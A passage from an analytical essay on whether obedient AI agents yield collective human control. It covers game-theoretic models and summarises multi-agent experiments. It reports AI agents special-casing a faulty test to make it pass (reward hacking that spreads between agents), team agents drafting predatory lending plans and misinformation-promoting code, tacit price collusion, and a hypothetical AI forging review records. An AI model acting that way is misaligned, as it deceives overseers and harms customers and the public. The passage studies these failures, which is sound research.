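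### Premises that would repair the inference

Five additional premises would support line 4 of the inference, which moves from each principal's control of its own system to people's collective control:

1. Every consequential decision has a human principal, who made it or can overrule it.
2. External effects are small, or the people who cause them pay for them.
3. Principals can reach agreements, even when they want different things, and enforce them.
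4. People can see the results of what their systems do, and reverse them, while there is still time.
5. No large group of people loses its means of influence.

A decision can lack a principal even if every AI system has one. Suppose a bank's AI lends only to people who have insurance, and an insurer's AI insures only people who have repaid a loan. Both systems obey their companies, but a newcomer to the country can get neither a loan nor insurance. Each company could change its own rule, but nobody decided to exclude newcomers, so newcomers have no one to appeal to.

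Long chains of delegation can also distance principals from decisions. Perrier (2026) shows in *Post-AGI Economies* that when agents pass a task on to other agents, the last agent's departure from what the principal wants is the sum of the changes at each step. Small changes may cancel out, but if they are all in the same direction, the principal may end up responsible for a decision they would never have made.

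When people don't pay for their external effects, they can each get exactly what they ordered and together make everyone worse off, as the ten firms do. Some of these effects are hard to price. One of Perrier's examples is a company that sells a service and also runs technology that shapes what its customers want. The service may be cheap and the customers willing, but they lose something that the price doesn't reflect, even if the company's AI is only doing what it was told.

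Without enforceable agreements, people may be unable to adopt a solution they all want. The peasants whose AI advisers correctly predicted the erosion were in this position.

Whether people can reverse a bad result depends partly on how quickly they respond. If a backlog of unread applications doubles every month, and people take six months to notice it and agree on a response, it will be 64 times as large by the time they act, and the experienced staff may have left.

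If most people lose their influence, the few who keep it can still satisfy the other premises among themselves by directing their systems, compensating one another, keeping their bargains and correcting their mistakes. That would leave a small group in control rather than humanity. Kulveit and colleagues expect the premise that most people keep their influence, in particular, to fail as AI replaces human labour.

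If all five premises hold, line 4 is hard to deny, at least for outcomes that depend on human decisions. The premises overlap, so people might manage without one of them. For example, people who can enforce agreements can bargain over external effects that have no price. Social scientists also know ways to satisfy individual premises, drawing on theorems about efficient markets, bargaining theory and studies of how villagers manage shared pastures.

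But meeting one condition may not help to meet another. Perrier proves a version of the market theorem for an economy with AI delegates. Only one of its seven conditions requires the delegates to choose as their principals would want. Even when all seven hold, the theorem guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, which can be true of an economy in which most people own almost nothing.

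### A penalty for dropping review

Each of the ten firms gains 2 by dropping human review, whatever the others do, so an enforced penalty above 2 makes dropping it unprofitable. The last row of the table shows the outcome after the earlier upgrade to more capable AI.

| Penalty per firm | What the firms do | Each firm's result | Money collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All drop review | −7 | 0 |
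| 1.9 | All drop review | −8.9 | 19 |
| 2.5 | All keep review | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5, after the upgrade | All drop review | −17.5 | 25 |

A penalty of 2.5 restores the good outcome without anyone incurring it, provided that inspectors catch every violation. If they catch only one in four, the penalty has to exceed 8. A firm could also tell its obedient AI to forge records of reviews that never took place, which would raise the necessary penalty further.

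The penalty also has to keep up with technology. After the upgrade, dropping review is worth 3 to a firm, so a penalty of 2.5 no longer deters anyone. A charge equal to the harm a firm does to the other nine would start at 9, which is still enough after the upgrade. If the private gain ever rose above the total harm, firms would pay the charge and drop their reviewers, as they should.

The firms might set the penalty themselves. Each prefers a payoff of 0 to one of −7, so all ten would vote for the penalty, even though each would drop review if nobody enforced it.

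If they let an agency set the penalty and keep the money, the agency has a reason to set the penalty too low. A penalty of 2.5 brings in nothing, while a penalty of 1.9 brings in 19 from firms that carry on without reviewers. Every AI system here, including the agency's, obeys its principal. The agency's AI could help by detecting forged records, but its obedience to the agency doesn't make the agency accountable to anyone else.

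A higher body could supervise the agency, but then somebody would have to supervise the higher body. Democracies deal with this problem partly by arranging supervision in a circle. An agency answers to a legislature, the legislature answers to voters, and courts protect the voters from both. This works only while officials need something from voters, such as votes, taxes or cooperation. Enforcing agreements therefore depends on people keeping their influence. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where that influence comes from, a penalty that works well today could later be enforced by an agency that nobody can direct.

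The authority may also not cover every firm. Suppose it covers only six of the ten, and the other four drop review. The six covered firms each get −4 and the other four each get −1. All ten do better than they would with no penalty, but the firms outside the authority do best, so the six have a reason to move out of its reach.

### Measuring obedience and cooperation separately

Sourbut and colleagues also offer a way to measure failures of control and failures of cooperation separately. In their delegation games, only the agents act, and every outcome has one value for an agent and another for its principal, which may differ. Four measures, each running from 0 to 1, describe how well the arrangement works:

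- **Individual alignment** is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. It equals 1 − *d*/2, where *d* is the distance between the two sets of preferences once they are on a common scale. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.
- **Individual capability** is how well an agent responds to what the others do. An agent scores 0.9 if it gets at least nine-tenths of the way from its worst available response to its best.
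- **Collective alignment** is how closely the agents' preferences match one another. It equals 1 minus their average distance from the preferences of the group as a whole, with more weight for agents that have more at stake.
- **Collective capability** is how well the agents cooperate, which is the *C* in the earlier formula.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of these measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed. Agents with perfect scores for obedience and competence may therefore work together well or badly.

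They illustrate the measures with two self-driving cars that can each take a motorway or a beachfront road. Either road is worse if both cars take it. The table gives the values for the first car and its passenger, then those for the second.

| First car | Second car | Value to the cars | Value to the passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
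| Beachfront | Motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better by its own values on the motorway, whatever the other car does, so both take it. The passengers get utilities of 2 and 3. The first car is badly aligned with its passenger, who likes the beachfront. It scores 1/3 on a simplified version of the measure, while the second car scores 5/6.

If both cars are perfectly obedient, the first takes the beachfront and the second takes the motorway, because those roads are never worse for their passengers and sometimes better. The passengers get 4 and 6, the highest total in the table. Obedience is enough here because the two passengers happen to want different roads.

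Suppose instead that the passengers want exactly what the cars were built to pursue. Both cars then take the motorway, and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the motorway, each passenger would average 4, but greater obedience can't bring this about because the cars were perfectly obedient from the start.

The main theorem puts a limit on how far the principals' average result can fall short of the best possible one:

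Loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) × Σ *s*ᵢ(1 − *A*ᵢ) + *r* × [(*W*₀ − *W*ₑ) + (1 − *C*)(*W*₁ − *W*₀)] + *R*

The sum covers losses from disobedience. *A*ᵢ is the alignment of agent *i*, *s*ᵢ is how much its principal has at stake, *n* is the number of principals, and *K* is a constant that depends on how we measure distance. *W*₀ − *W*ₑ covers the agents' individual mistakes, because *W*ₑ is the worst average result they might settle on given how fallible they are. The term with *C* covers failures to cooperate, and *r* converts the agents' units into the principals'. *R* corrects for agents that give some principals' interests too much weight compared with others'.

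Perfect obedience removes the sum, and perfect competence removes *W*₀ − *W*ₑ. For the two passengers who both want the motorway, *W*₁ is 4 and *W*₀ is 3, so they can still lose up to 1 − *C*. Taking turns raises *C* to 1 and removes that loss too.

This is reliable only if the agents are almost perfectly competent. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which flawless agents always reach the ideal result, but agents that make even slight errors may end up close to the worst one. They add that many games are more forgiving. Hammond and colleagues raise a similar concern about networks of agents, where errors that would be acceptable in isolation could compound.

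A perfect score on every measure doesn't determine how the payoffs are divided. If one passenger always had the motorway, they would get 6 and the other 2, the same average as when they take turns.

The theorem is less informative about cooperation than it looks, because collective capability measures how well the agents do by any means, including contracts, norms and institutions. A low *C* shows that the principals are losing out, but not how they could do better. The theorem is also about how well principals fare, not whether they make the decisions. If their agents settled everything among themselves, people might do very well, but they would not be in control.

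### Capable agents that can see the whole

In 2022, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth considered what would happen if people combined several aligned agents into one organisation. He began with properties that clearly don't carry over from parts to wholes. He understood transistors, how to connect them into a processor, and how to program and train a neural network on it, but not what goes on inside the trained network. Similarly, a transistor is only a tool, but if AI agents are possible at all, people can build an agent out of transistors.

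Wentworth thought there was a decent argument that alignment is different if the agents are capable enough. Such agents could model one another and coordinate well, so each could predict which of its actions would keep the whole organisation aligned. They would take those actions because they all want the organisation to be aligned.

The argument fails for agents that can't see the whole. Wentworth's example was a scheme where many people each handle a small part of a large problem. People rarely understand the whole of a big organisation, and he estimated that they can communicate five to seven words at best on a large scale. In his analogy, checking every logic gate in a computer running a malicious program would do almost nothing to stop the program. The more pieces people divide a task into, the more the result depends on how the pieces fit together.

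Defenders of dividing tasks up replied that people could choose to combine understandable parts into an understandable whole, as engineers have done with some very complicated systems. They had never expected good parts to guarantee a good whole. One reader suggested that even a large network of aligned parts would probably avoid the worst outcomes if the parts had clean interfaces, and that optimists regard ordinary language as such an interface. Wentworth was surprised that anyone would, and answered that language loses a great deal of information, as when a client can't explain to a seller what they want.

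These replies concern limited agents, but the argument about capable agents also has a gap. It assumes that every agent wants the whole to be aligned, whereas an obedient agent wants what its own principal wants. Even if the ten firms' AI systems foresaw the bad result perfectly, they would still send the extra messages, because an AI that held back for the sake of the other nine firms would be disobeying its principal.

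Wentworth's optimistic argument therefore supports line 4 best when the principals already share an aim, as the departments of a well-run company might. More capable agents could then prevent most coordination failures. When principals want different things, being able to see the whole system doesn't give their agents a reason to protect it.

### How engineers make guarantees add up

Engineers often need a guarantee about a system that is too large to test as a whole. Ten agents that can each be in 100 states have 10²⁰ joint states. One solution is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part has a contract that guarantees how it will behave if the other parts meet stated assumptions.

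*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this method to groups of learning agents. Each agent has an obligation and may rely on the others to meet theirs. This circular reasoning can be sound, because if every agent meets its obligation at each step as long as all of them have done so up to then, no agent can be the first to fail. The contract can certify the group as safe only if the obligations together imply the group's goal.

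The cupboard with two locks shows why that last requirement matters. Suppose each agent promises to open its lock only when it sees that the other lock is shut. If both look at the same moment, they can both keep their promises and still open the cupboard. Suppose instead that one agent promises to open its lock only in even-numbered minutes, the other only in odd-numbered minutes, and both to relock before the minute ends. The cupboard then stays shut as long as their clocks agree. An inspector can check each agent separately, but only because somebody has already worked out that the two promises together keep the cupboard shut.

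*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that no study has yet offered a general method of this kind for groups of AI agents. Language models can give different outputs for the same input, which makes it hard to write a contract for them. According to the survey, it is more feasible to check the rules by which agents exchange messages. Such a check could show, for example, that two agents will never get stuck waiting for each other.

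Researchers in computer security have worked out in more detail which guarantees survive when people connect systems. Restrictiveness, which limits what a user can infer about secret information, is one of them. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) showed that connecting restrictive systems always produces a restrictive system.

Non-interference is less robust. It requires, roughly, that nothing done by users with access to secrets affects what other users see. Two systems can each have this property but form a combined system that lacks it. In *The composability of non-interference* (1995), Zakinthinos and Lee proved that the property is preserved if there is no feedback, meaning that no system's output returns to it as input, directly or through other systems. They also found a way to preserve it when connecting systems with feedback. John McLean, who developed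 a more general theory in 1994, likewise found that feedback tends to cause more problems than running systems side by side or in sequence.

These results show that particular guarantees can compose, even though Franco and Gershenson proved that safety doesn't compose in general. The results are about secrecy, so they don't show that control composes too. They also suggest that trouble is more likely when there is a lot of feedback between agents, as when they bargain, set prices and react to one another's prices, than when they pass a document down a line.

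Engineers also have the advantage of choosing both the parts and the connections. In a market, by contrast, anyone can introduce a new agent without first signing a contract with everyone it will affect. Somebody would need the authority to require such a contract, and the people affected would need some influence over its terms.

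## Evidence from experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers who experiment with groups of real AI systems can't assume, as a formal modeller can, that every system obeys perfectly. If a group goes wrong, the reason may be that one member disobeyed. That would be evidence against line 2 of the inference, which says that each system reliably tries to do what its principal intends, but not against line 4.

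Nearly all of these experiments use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and most give the whole group a single job. A few give each agent its own firm or household to look after, which is closer to the situation in line 4.

### One agent compared with a team of its copies

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how a single AI agent and a team of agents running on the same model handle the same tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its Claude models.

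In ten of the 12 tasks, a consultancy had to write a business plan. Each of these tasks was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. For example, one client was a bank that wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% within 18 months, a goal that lenders have pursued illegally by overcharging minority borrowers. In the other two tasks, a software team had to write a program. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract the most views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

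Shen and colleagues scored every result for business success and for ethics. AI graders rated the business plans from 1 to 7 on each, judging ethics by eight principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The researchers scored the programs directly by running them and counting views, costs, articles containing misinformation and missed cases of sepsis.

Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher than single agents on business but lower on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. They also refused more often, and refusals received nearly perfect ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points when all refusals were excluded.

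AI graders might simply reward cautious language, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the plans by what would happen if a company carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' plans averaged 0.38 and the single agents' plans 0.72. Only one person rated each plan, and the raters were not experts in ethics, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the AI graders also scored the teams' plans lower, giving the same plans averages of 0.42 for teams and 0.85 for single agents.

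For example, in response to the bank's request, a single agent refused to exploit poor and minority customers and instead proposed clearer fees and lessons in managing money. A team proposed finding areas where households earned less than $45,000, selling people there loans designed to be refinanced every 18 months, and preparing documents to defend the scheme to regulators. The single agent scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics, while the team scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

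The team was not obviously less obedient than the single agent. The bank had asked for a plan to target its most profitable customers, pointing out that many of them were poor, and the team gave it roughly what it wanted. Shen and colleagues measured how well the agents kept to their developer's principles, not how well they obeyed the client. By the narrow definition of obedience, the team served its client better than the single agent did, but served Anthropic worse. The consultancy tasks therefore show that a group can lose the safeguard of being willing to refuse, but not that a group of obedient agents will fail its principal.

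The news task comes closer to showing that. The client asked that no more than 5% of the recommended articles contain misinformation. One team's documentation listed limiting misinformation among its goals, but a different agent had written the ranking code, which moved articles up the list if they looked like misinformation. As a result, 44 of the team's 50 recommendations contained misinformation. A single agent given the same task also missed the target, but 10 of its 50 recommendations contained misinformation.

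### How teams lose sight of a shared rule

After reading the agents' messages, Shen and colleagues proposed two explanations for the gap. The first is that dividing a task tends to remove any rule that applies to the whole task. A manager agent splits the work, and each worker thinks about its own piece. In the consultancies, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that only searched the web or projected revenue did not. In the news task, 30 of the 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of the 50 teams relied on a language model alone.

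The other explanation is that objections had little effect. In the consultancies, colleagues ignored agents who raised concerns by email and later stopped writing to them. As a result, the agent that wrote the final plan heard mostly from those who were willing to help. Other agents could have rejected a harmful proposal but only added a warning to it. In one software team, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced program, but approved the strategy without comment. Having a reviewer can make matters worse if everyone else assumes that ethics is the reviewer's job.

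Reorganising the teams made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchies, flat groups and groups arranged around a hub. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. The individual agents mattered more. The plans became less ethical as the researchers told a larger share of the agents to ignore ethics.

### Better agents sometimes made better teams

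Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis care | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In consultancy and sepsis care, single agents scored about the same as before, and teams improved to nearly the same level. This supports the hope that groups of agents will be reliable if engineers make the individual agents reliable enough. However, a few Opus 4.5 teams still wrote very unethical plans for a car factory and for an election campaign, which the averages don't show.

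In news recommendation, moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 raised the scores of single agents and teams by the same 0.213, so the gap between them didn't change. Because the improvement was larger than the gap, a team of Opus 4.5 agents scored about 0.07 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent.

OpenAI's GPT models showed no consistent gap between single agents and teams. With GPT-4.1, single agents already scored so low on ethics that teams had little room to do worse. Teams of GPT-5-Mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format. When Shen and colleagues also graded the GPT plans by OpenAI's own published rules, single agents did better in only some of the tasks. They conclude that alignment does not compose "by default", and claim only that the gap exists for some models in realistic situations. Their results support this claim, which is more careful than Großmann's slogan.

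### Cheating that spreads

The consultancy teams may have been following their client's wishes, but the agents in another set of experiments clearly broke their instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its program required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing a program that detected the test and returned the wrong answer it required.

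In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a record of one another's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Cheating also spread when nobody had approved it. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one cheater. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

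Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Warnings from honest agents prevented more cheating when they came early. In one experiment with unmarked work, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

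The team instructions also led some agents to cheat. Some agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they could have seen any other agent do it. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When single agents read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from a team's instructions and left the record empty, 4 of 68 did. So telling agents how their work will be judged can weaken a rule almost as much as showing them a bad example.

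The results also varied between models and tasks. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. But in the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second problem.

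These experiments are mainly evidence about line 2. A company could test an agent by itself, find that it follows instructions, and still see it disobey when it works with other agents. Opus 5.5's behaviour suggests this isn't inevitable, but a company would have to test its agents in realistic groups to find out whether they would disobey.

### Speaking order, majorities and memory

A group's decisions can change even when its members and their instructions stay the same. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, invented 5,760 credit applications and had four agents consider each one in turn. The agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, and the last one to speak made the decision. The researchers tried all 24 speaking orders with each of four models.

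With small models, the approval rate ranged from 67% to over 95% depending on the speaking order. It was lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. For large models, the paper gives the range as 14 percentage points in one place and more than 21 in another, though even 14 points would matter to applicants. However, changing the order also changed which role made the final decision, which may explain some of the effect.

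Letting the agents vote independently removed the effect of order but could cause a different problem. When the smallest model acted as judge and combined the votes, it approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit. Bajaj and colleagues argue that safety depends on how agents are connected and not on the model, but a larger model avoided this failure, approving 75% of the applicants with poor credit and 90% of those with good credit.

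In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, Giordano De Marzo and colleagues studied how strongly agents follow a majority. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, ranging from immigration to cats and dogs. In groups of typically 50 agents, the researchers repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it all the others' opinions and asked which opinion it supported.

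Let *m* be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so that it runs from −1 to 1. The probability *P* that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the formula

*P* = ½ × [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly the agent conforms, and *h* measures its own preference for the first opinion.

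Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. If the group is evenly split, an agent chooses the opinion it prefers 69% of the time. If 95% of the group holds the other opinion, it chooses the one it prefers about 6% of the time. Such a majority can therefore persist even though every agent prefers the other opinion. When *β* is 2, this can happen as long as *h* is less than about 0.27. If *h* is larger, the group returns to the opinion its agents prefer.

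By this measure, a majority against the model's own preference could persist for over 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with ChatGPT. But groups of Gemma agents always ended up favoring renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when nearly all of them started out favoring fossil fuels.

Adding agents with fixed opinions could sometimes change a group's opinion permanently. On one question about gender, the researchers added 35 such agents to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the researchers removed the added agents. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

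This is weak evidence about obedience, because De Marzo and colleagues call an agent aligned if it holds the opinion it favours by default, and no principal had asked it to hold that opinion. The agents also had no memory of their earlier statements and saw only a list of other agents' views, so their reliance on the list is hardly surprising. The result matters more for people who treat several AI advisers as independent sources. If the advisers have read one another's answers, agreement among ten of them may be little stronger evidence than one adviser's answer.

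A group can also develop a preference that its members don't show individually. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), had agents interact repeatedly until they settled on shared conventions. Even when agents appeared to have no preference between the options in their first interaction, the groups came to favour particular ones. The researchers attribute this to the different memories that agents built up as they interacted.

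For example, suppose new agents choose between the names A and B with equal probability, but an agent that remembers one success with each name chooses A 60% of the time. A test of new agents would show no bias, while a group of experienced agents would drift towards A. The individual agents are biased in this example, but only once they have a history, so a tester could find the bias by giving them invented memories. Testing agents separately can therefore reveal more about the group if the tests cover the situations that the group will create.

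### Reliable results from unreliable agents

Human institutions rarely assume that everyone in them is reliable, which is why they have auditors and referees. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies this idea to a system for writing documents. One agent, the Composer, writes a draft, and another, the Corroborator, checks its claims against the sources and rejects it if any are unsupported. The Critic then marks the draft out of 100. The software prevents the Critic from opening the sources, so it has to judge whether the text makes sense by itself. The draft goes back to the Composer until the Critic gives it at least 85.

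Across 474 writing projects, the Corroborator flagged 52% of the documents it checked as containing fabricated material. The system completed 69% of the projects. In the 98 projects with full records of the Critic's marks, the marks rose by an average of 25 points from the first draft to the last.

In one project, Waites gave the system the impossible task of summarising a body of research from a list of search results. The Composer's first draft invented themes for the papers, and the Corroborator rejected it. The third draft was an honest list, but the Critic gave it only 28 because it wasn't a summary. In the fourth, although nobody had told the agents to refuse, the Composer refused to make anything up and suggested four alternatives, and the Critic gave it 85.

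This is encouraging, but Waites had no comparison group, such as a single agent given the same number of attempts. The Critic's marks both guided the revisions and measured the improvement. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign that the Corroborator was discriminating properly, but coin tosses would also have produced one. A person supervised the system throughout, and the system drafted the paper about itself.

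Waites divided the work and appointed reviewers, as did Shen and colleagues, but their results differ, most likely because the Corroborator could stop a draft, whereas the agents with scruples in the consultancies could only send emails. If so, a shared rule still holds when work is divided if somebody gives one agent the job of enforcing it and the power to do so. Waites could arrange this because he had designed the whole system, which nobody in a market has done.

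### Whose agents were they?

None of the experiments so far involved principals who wanted different things.

| Experiment | Whom the agents served | What counted as good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | One client per task | Following the developer's principles |
| Vaid | One set of instructions for all | Not tailoring code to the tests |
| Bajaj and colleagues | One lender | Fair decisions that reflect credit risk |
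| De Marzo and colleagues | Nobody | Holding the model's default opinion |
| Ashery and colleagues | Nobody | Having no preference between conventions |
| Waites | One user per project | Making only supported claims |

These experiments therefore can't refute line 4, and Großmann's caveat that the agents may not have been perfectly aligned beforehand also applies. They are better evidence about line 3, the claim that a principal can direct and correct an obedient system. In a team of agents, a rule can get lost between them without the principal noticing. The news company, for example, could have deleted a line of code, but nobody knew it was there.

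### Rival sellers

Market experiments come closer to testing line 4, because each agent works for a different firm. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a typical design. Two agents based on GPT-4 each set prices for a different firm over 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. After each round, the agents see both firms' prices and their own sales. They can consult the last 100 rounds and their own notes, but they can't talk to each other.

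Agents in this position can learn to keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose each firm earns 10 per round at a high price. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 18 once, but the rival then cuts its own price and both earn 5 from then on. The first firm gains 8 in the first round and loses 5 in every later round, so it is worse off after two more rounds. An agent that aims for long-run profit will therefore keep its price high.

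*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) measured how far prices rose above the level expected from firms that consider only the current round. "Patient" agents are those that give weight to future profits.

| Agents setting the prices | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
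| Two agents with unequal amounts of data | 7% |

Collusion was weak among five sellers and between agents that differed in patience or data. It failed altogether when a language model faced an older kind of pricing program that couldn't interpret its signals. Some markets may be more vulnerable to collusion, though. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms used GPT-4 to decide how much to produce. The four largest, which together had 95% of the market, consistently produced less than they would have in a one-round equilibrium, and every firm earned at least its equilibrium profit. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents colluded more steadily after researchers tuned their instructions for profit, as real firms would want to do anyway.

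Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that this kind of collusion happens because each agent faithfully pursues the goal it was given. That seems right if the goal is simply profit. But the owner may also want to stay within competition law, and in that case an agent that colludes has followed its instructions without serving its owner's intentions.

The sellers benefit from the high prices. Buyers bear the cost, and they have no agents in these experiments and no way to respond. These prices are therefore an external effect, much like the ten firms' extra messages, except that those firms also harmed themselves.

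### A shared reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the agents themselves cause harm. Each of four agents has instructions to keep one electricity user supplied. They produce surplus power by day and need more at night. They can store power privately, cut their demand, or give to and draw from a shared reserve. Nobody tells them to protect the reserve, and they can't communicate.

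The reserve refills fastest when it is half full, as a fish population does. Suppose it holds 100 units and can regain at most 10 per round. If it starts half full and four agents take 2.5 units each per round, it stays half full. If they take 3 each, demand is 1.2 times the maximum refill rate, and the reserve loses 2 units in the first round. It then refills more slowly and loses more each round, until in the fourteenth it can't supply all the agents.

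The researchers tried the same ratio with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. With all three, the agents drew the reserve below its most productive level within five to seven rounds on average, which left less for them later. When demand was no higher than the fastest refill rate, the agents preserved the reserve with all three models.

This result fits the optimists' view better than the critics', although it resembles the failure that critics of the inference predict, in which agents that work for different users ruin something they all need. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that the reserve would survive if ideal agents each cared only about their own user but gave enough weight to the future. The real agents were too short-sighted even for their own users' good. Obedient agents with more foresight might have avoided the problem without any agreement.

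Short-sightedness also explains many of the failures in GovSim, an earlier simulation in which agents share a fishery, a pasture or an environment they can pollute. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about long-term consequences. Newer models may do better at this. Foresight helps less when the selfish choice really is better for the agent making it, as it was for the ten firms.

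Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. In one of their games, each player can keep one unit or contribute it to a common fund, which doubles the contributions and shares the result equally among all players. Each player ends up with 2 units if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. A player that contributes gets back half a unit from its own contribution in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so in the larger group it gives up almost the whole unit to benefit the others.

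The researchers asked three language models to write strategies for imaginary users. Some users wanted an assistant that put the group first, and others wanted a selfish one. The researchers then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of someone who was doing better. In larger groups, selfish assistants came to dominate and everyone ended up with poor results.

Here the agents' obedience did not prevent the bad outcome. Users asked for selfish assistants because selfish assistants did better, and the assistants complied. A more obedient assistant would have followed the same request more closely. Willis and colleagues treat the result as a guide to where imitation pushes people, not as a forecast. The users in their study could not discuss the problem or make rules about it.

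### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a version of the GovSim fishery and could make laws. In each round they chose how much to catch, discussed possible laws, wrote them as short computer programs and voted on them. The laws could fine agents for catching too much, move resources from one agent to another, or expel an agent. In the hardest version, the fishery could not support all five.

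The agents readily wrote laws that would have saved the group, including laws to expel members, but almost always voted the expulsions down. They had identified a solution and had a way to enforce it, but they couldn't agree on who should lose, and better forecasts would not have settled that. The researchers could change how willing the agents were to make sacrifices, so the votes partly reflect how the researchers set up the agents.

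The agents were also voting on their own survival and didn't represent any people. If each had represented a fishing village, the villagers might have found a solution that the agents didn't, such as paying one village to stop fishing. Or the villagers might have told their obedient agents to vote no.

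## Evidence from AI and automated systems already in use

Laboratory experiments leave out most of what surrounds AI systems already in use, such as employers, regulators and customers who can go elsewhere. Many of the systems in use are also simpler than the agents in the experiments. A program that drafts cover letters or sets the price of petrol has one narrow job, so when many people use it and the combined result is bad, hidden disobedience is an unlikely explanation. Großmann warns against treating a harmful outcome as proof of misalignment, because people can nearly always say afterwards that they never intended the outcome.

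Most studies of these systems measure harm to something people share, such as the variety of new stories or the usefulness of job applications. Such harm doesn't by itself show that people have lost control over what they share. A town with a littered park has lost control of it only if residents can't agree to clean it, or if they try and fail.

### Better stories that resemble one another

The clearest causal evidence comes from writing, where researchers can randomly assign who gets help from AI. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for either one opening idea or up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

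Readers scored stories by writers with access to five AI-generated ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story was). The least creative writers, as measured by a word test, gained the most. But stories by writers with access to AI also resembled one another more. Access to one idea raised a story's similarity to the others by 0.87 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This increase is larger than it sounds, because the scores of all the unaided stories lay within about 8 points of one another.

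Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, like the one the ten firms faced. Their experiment supports only part of the comparison. Writers produced better stories that were more alike, but the experiment doesn't show that readers would have preferred a more varied collection of worse stories.

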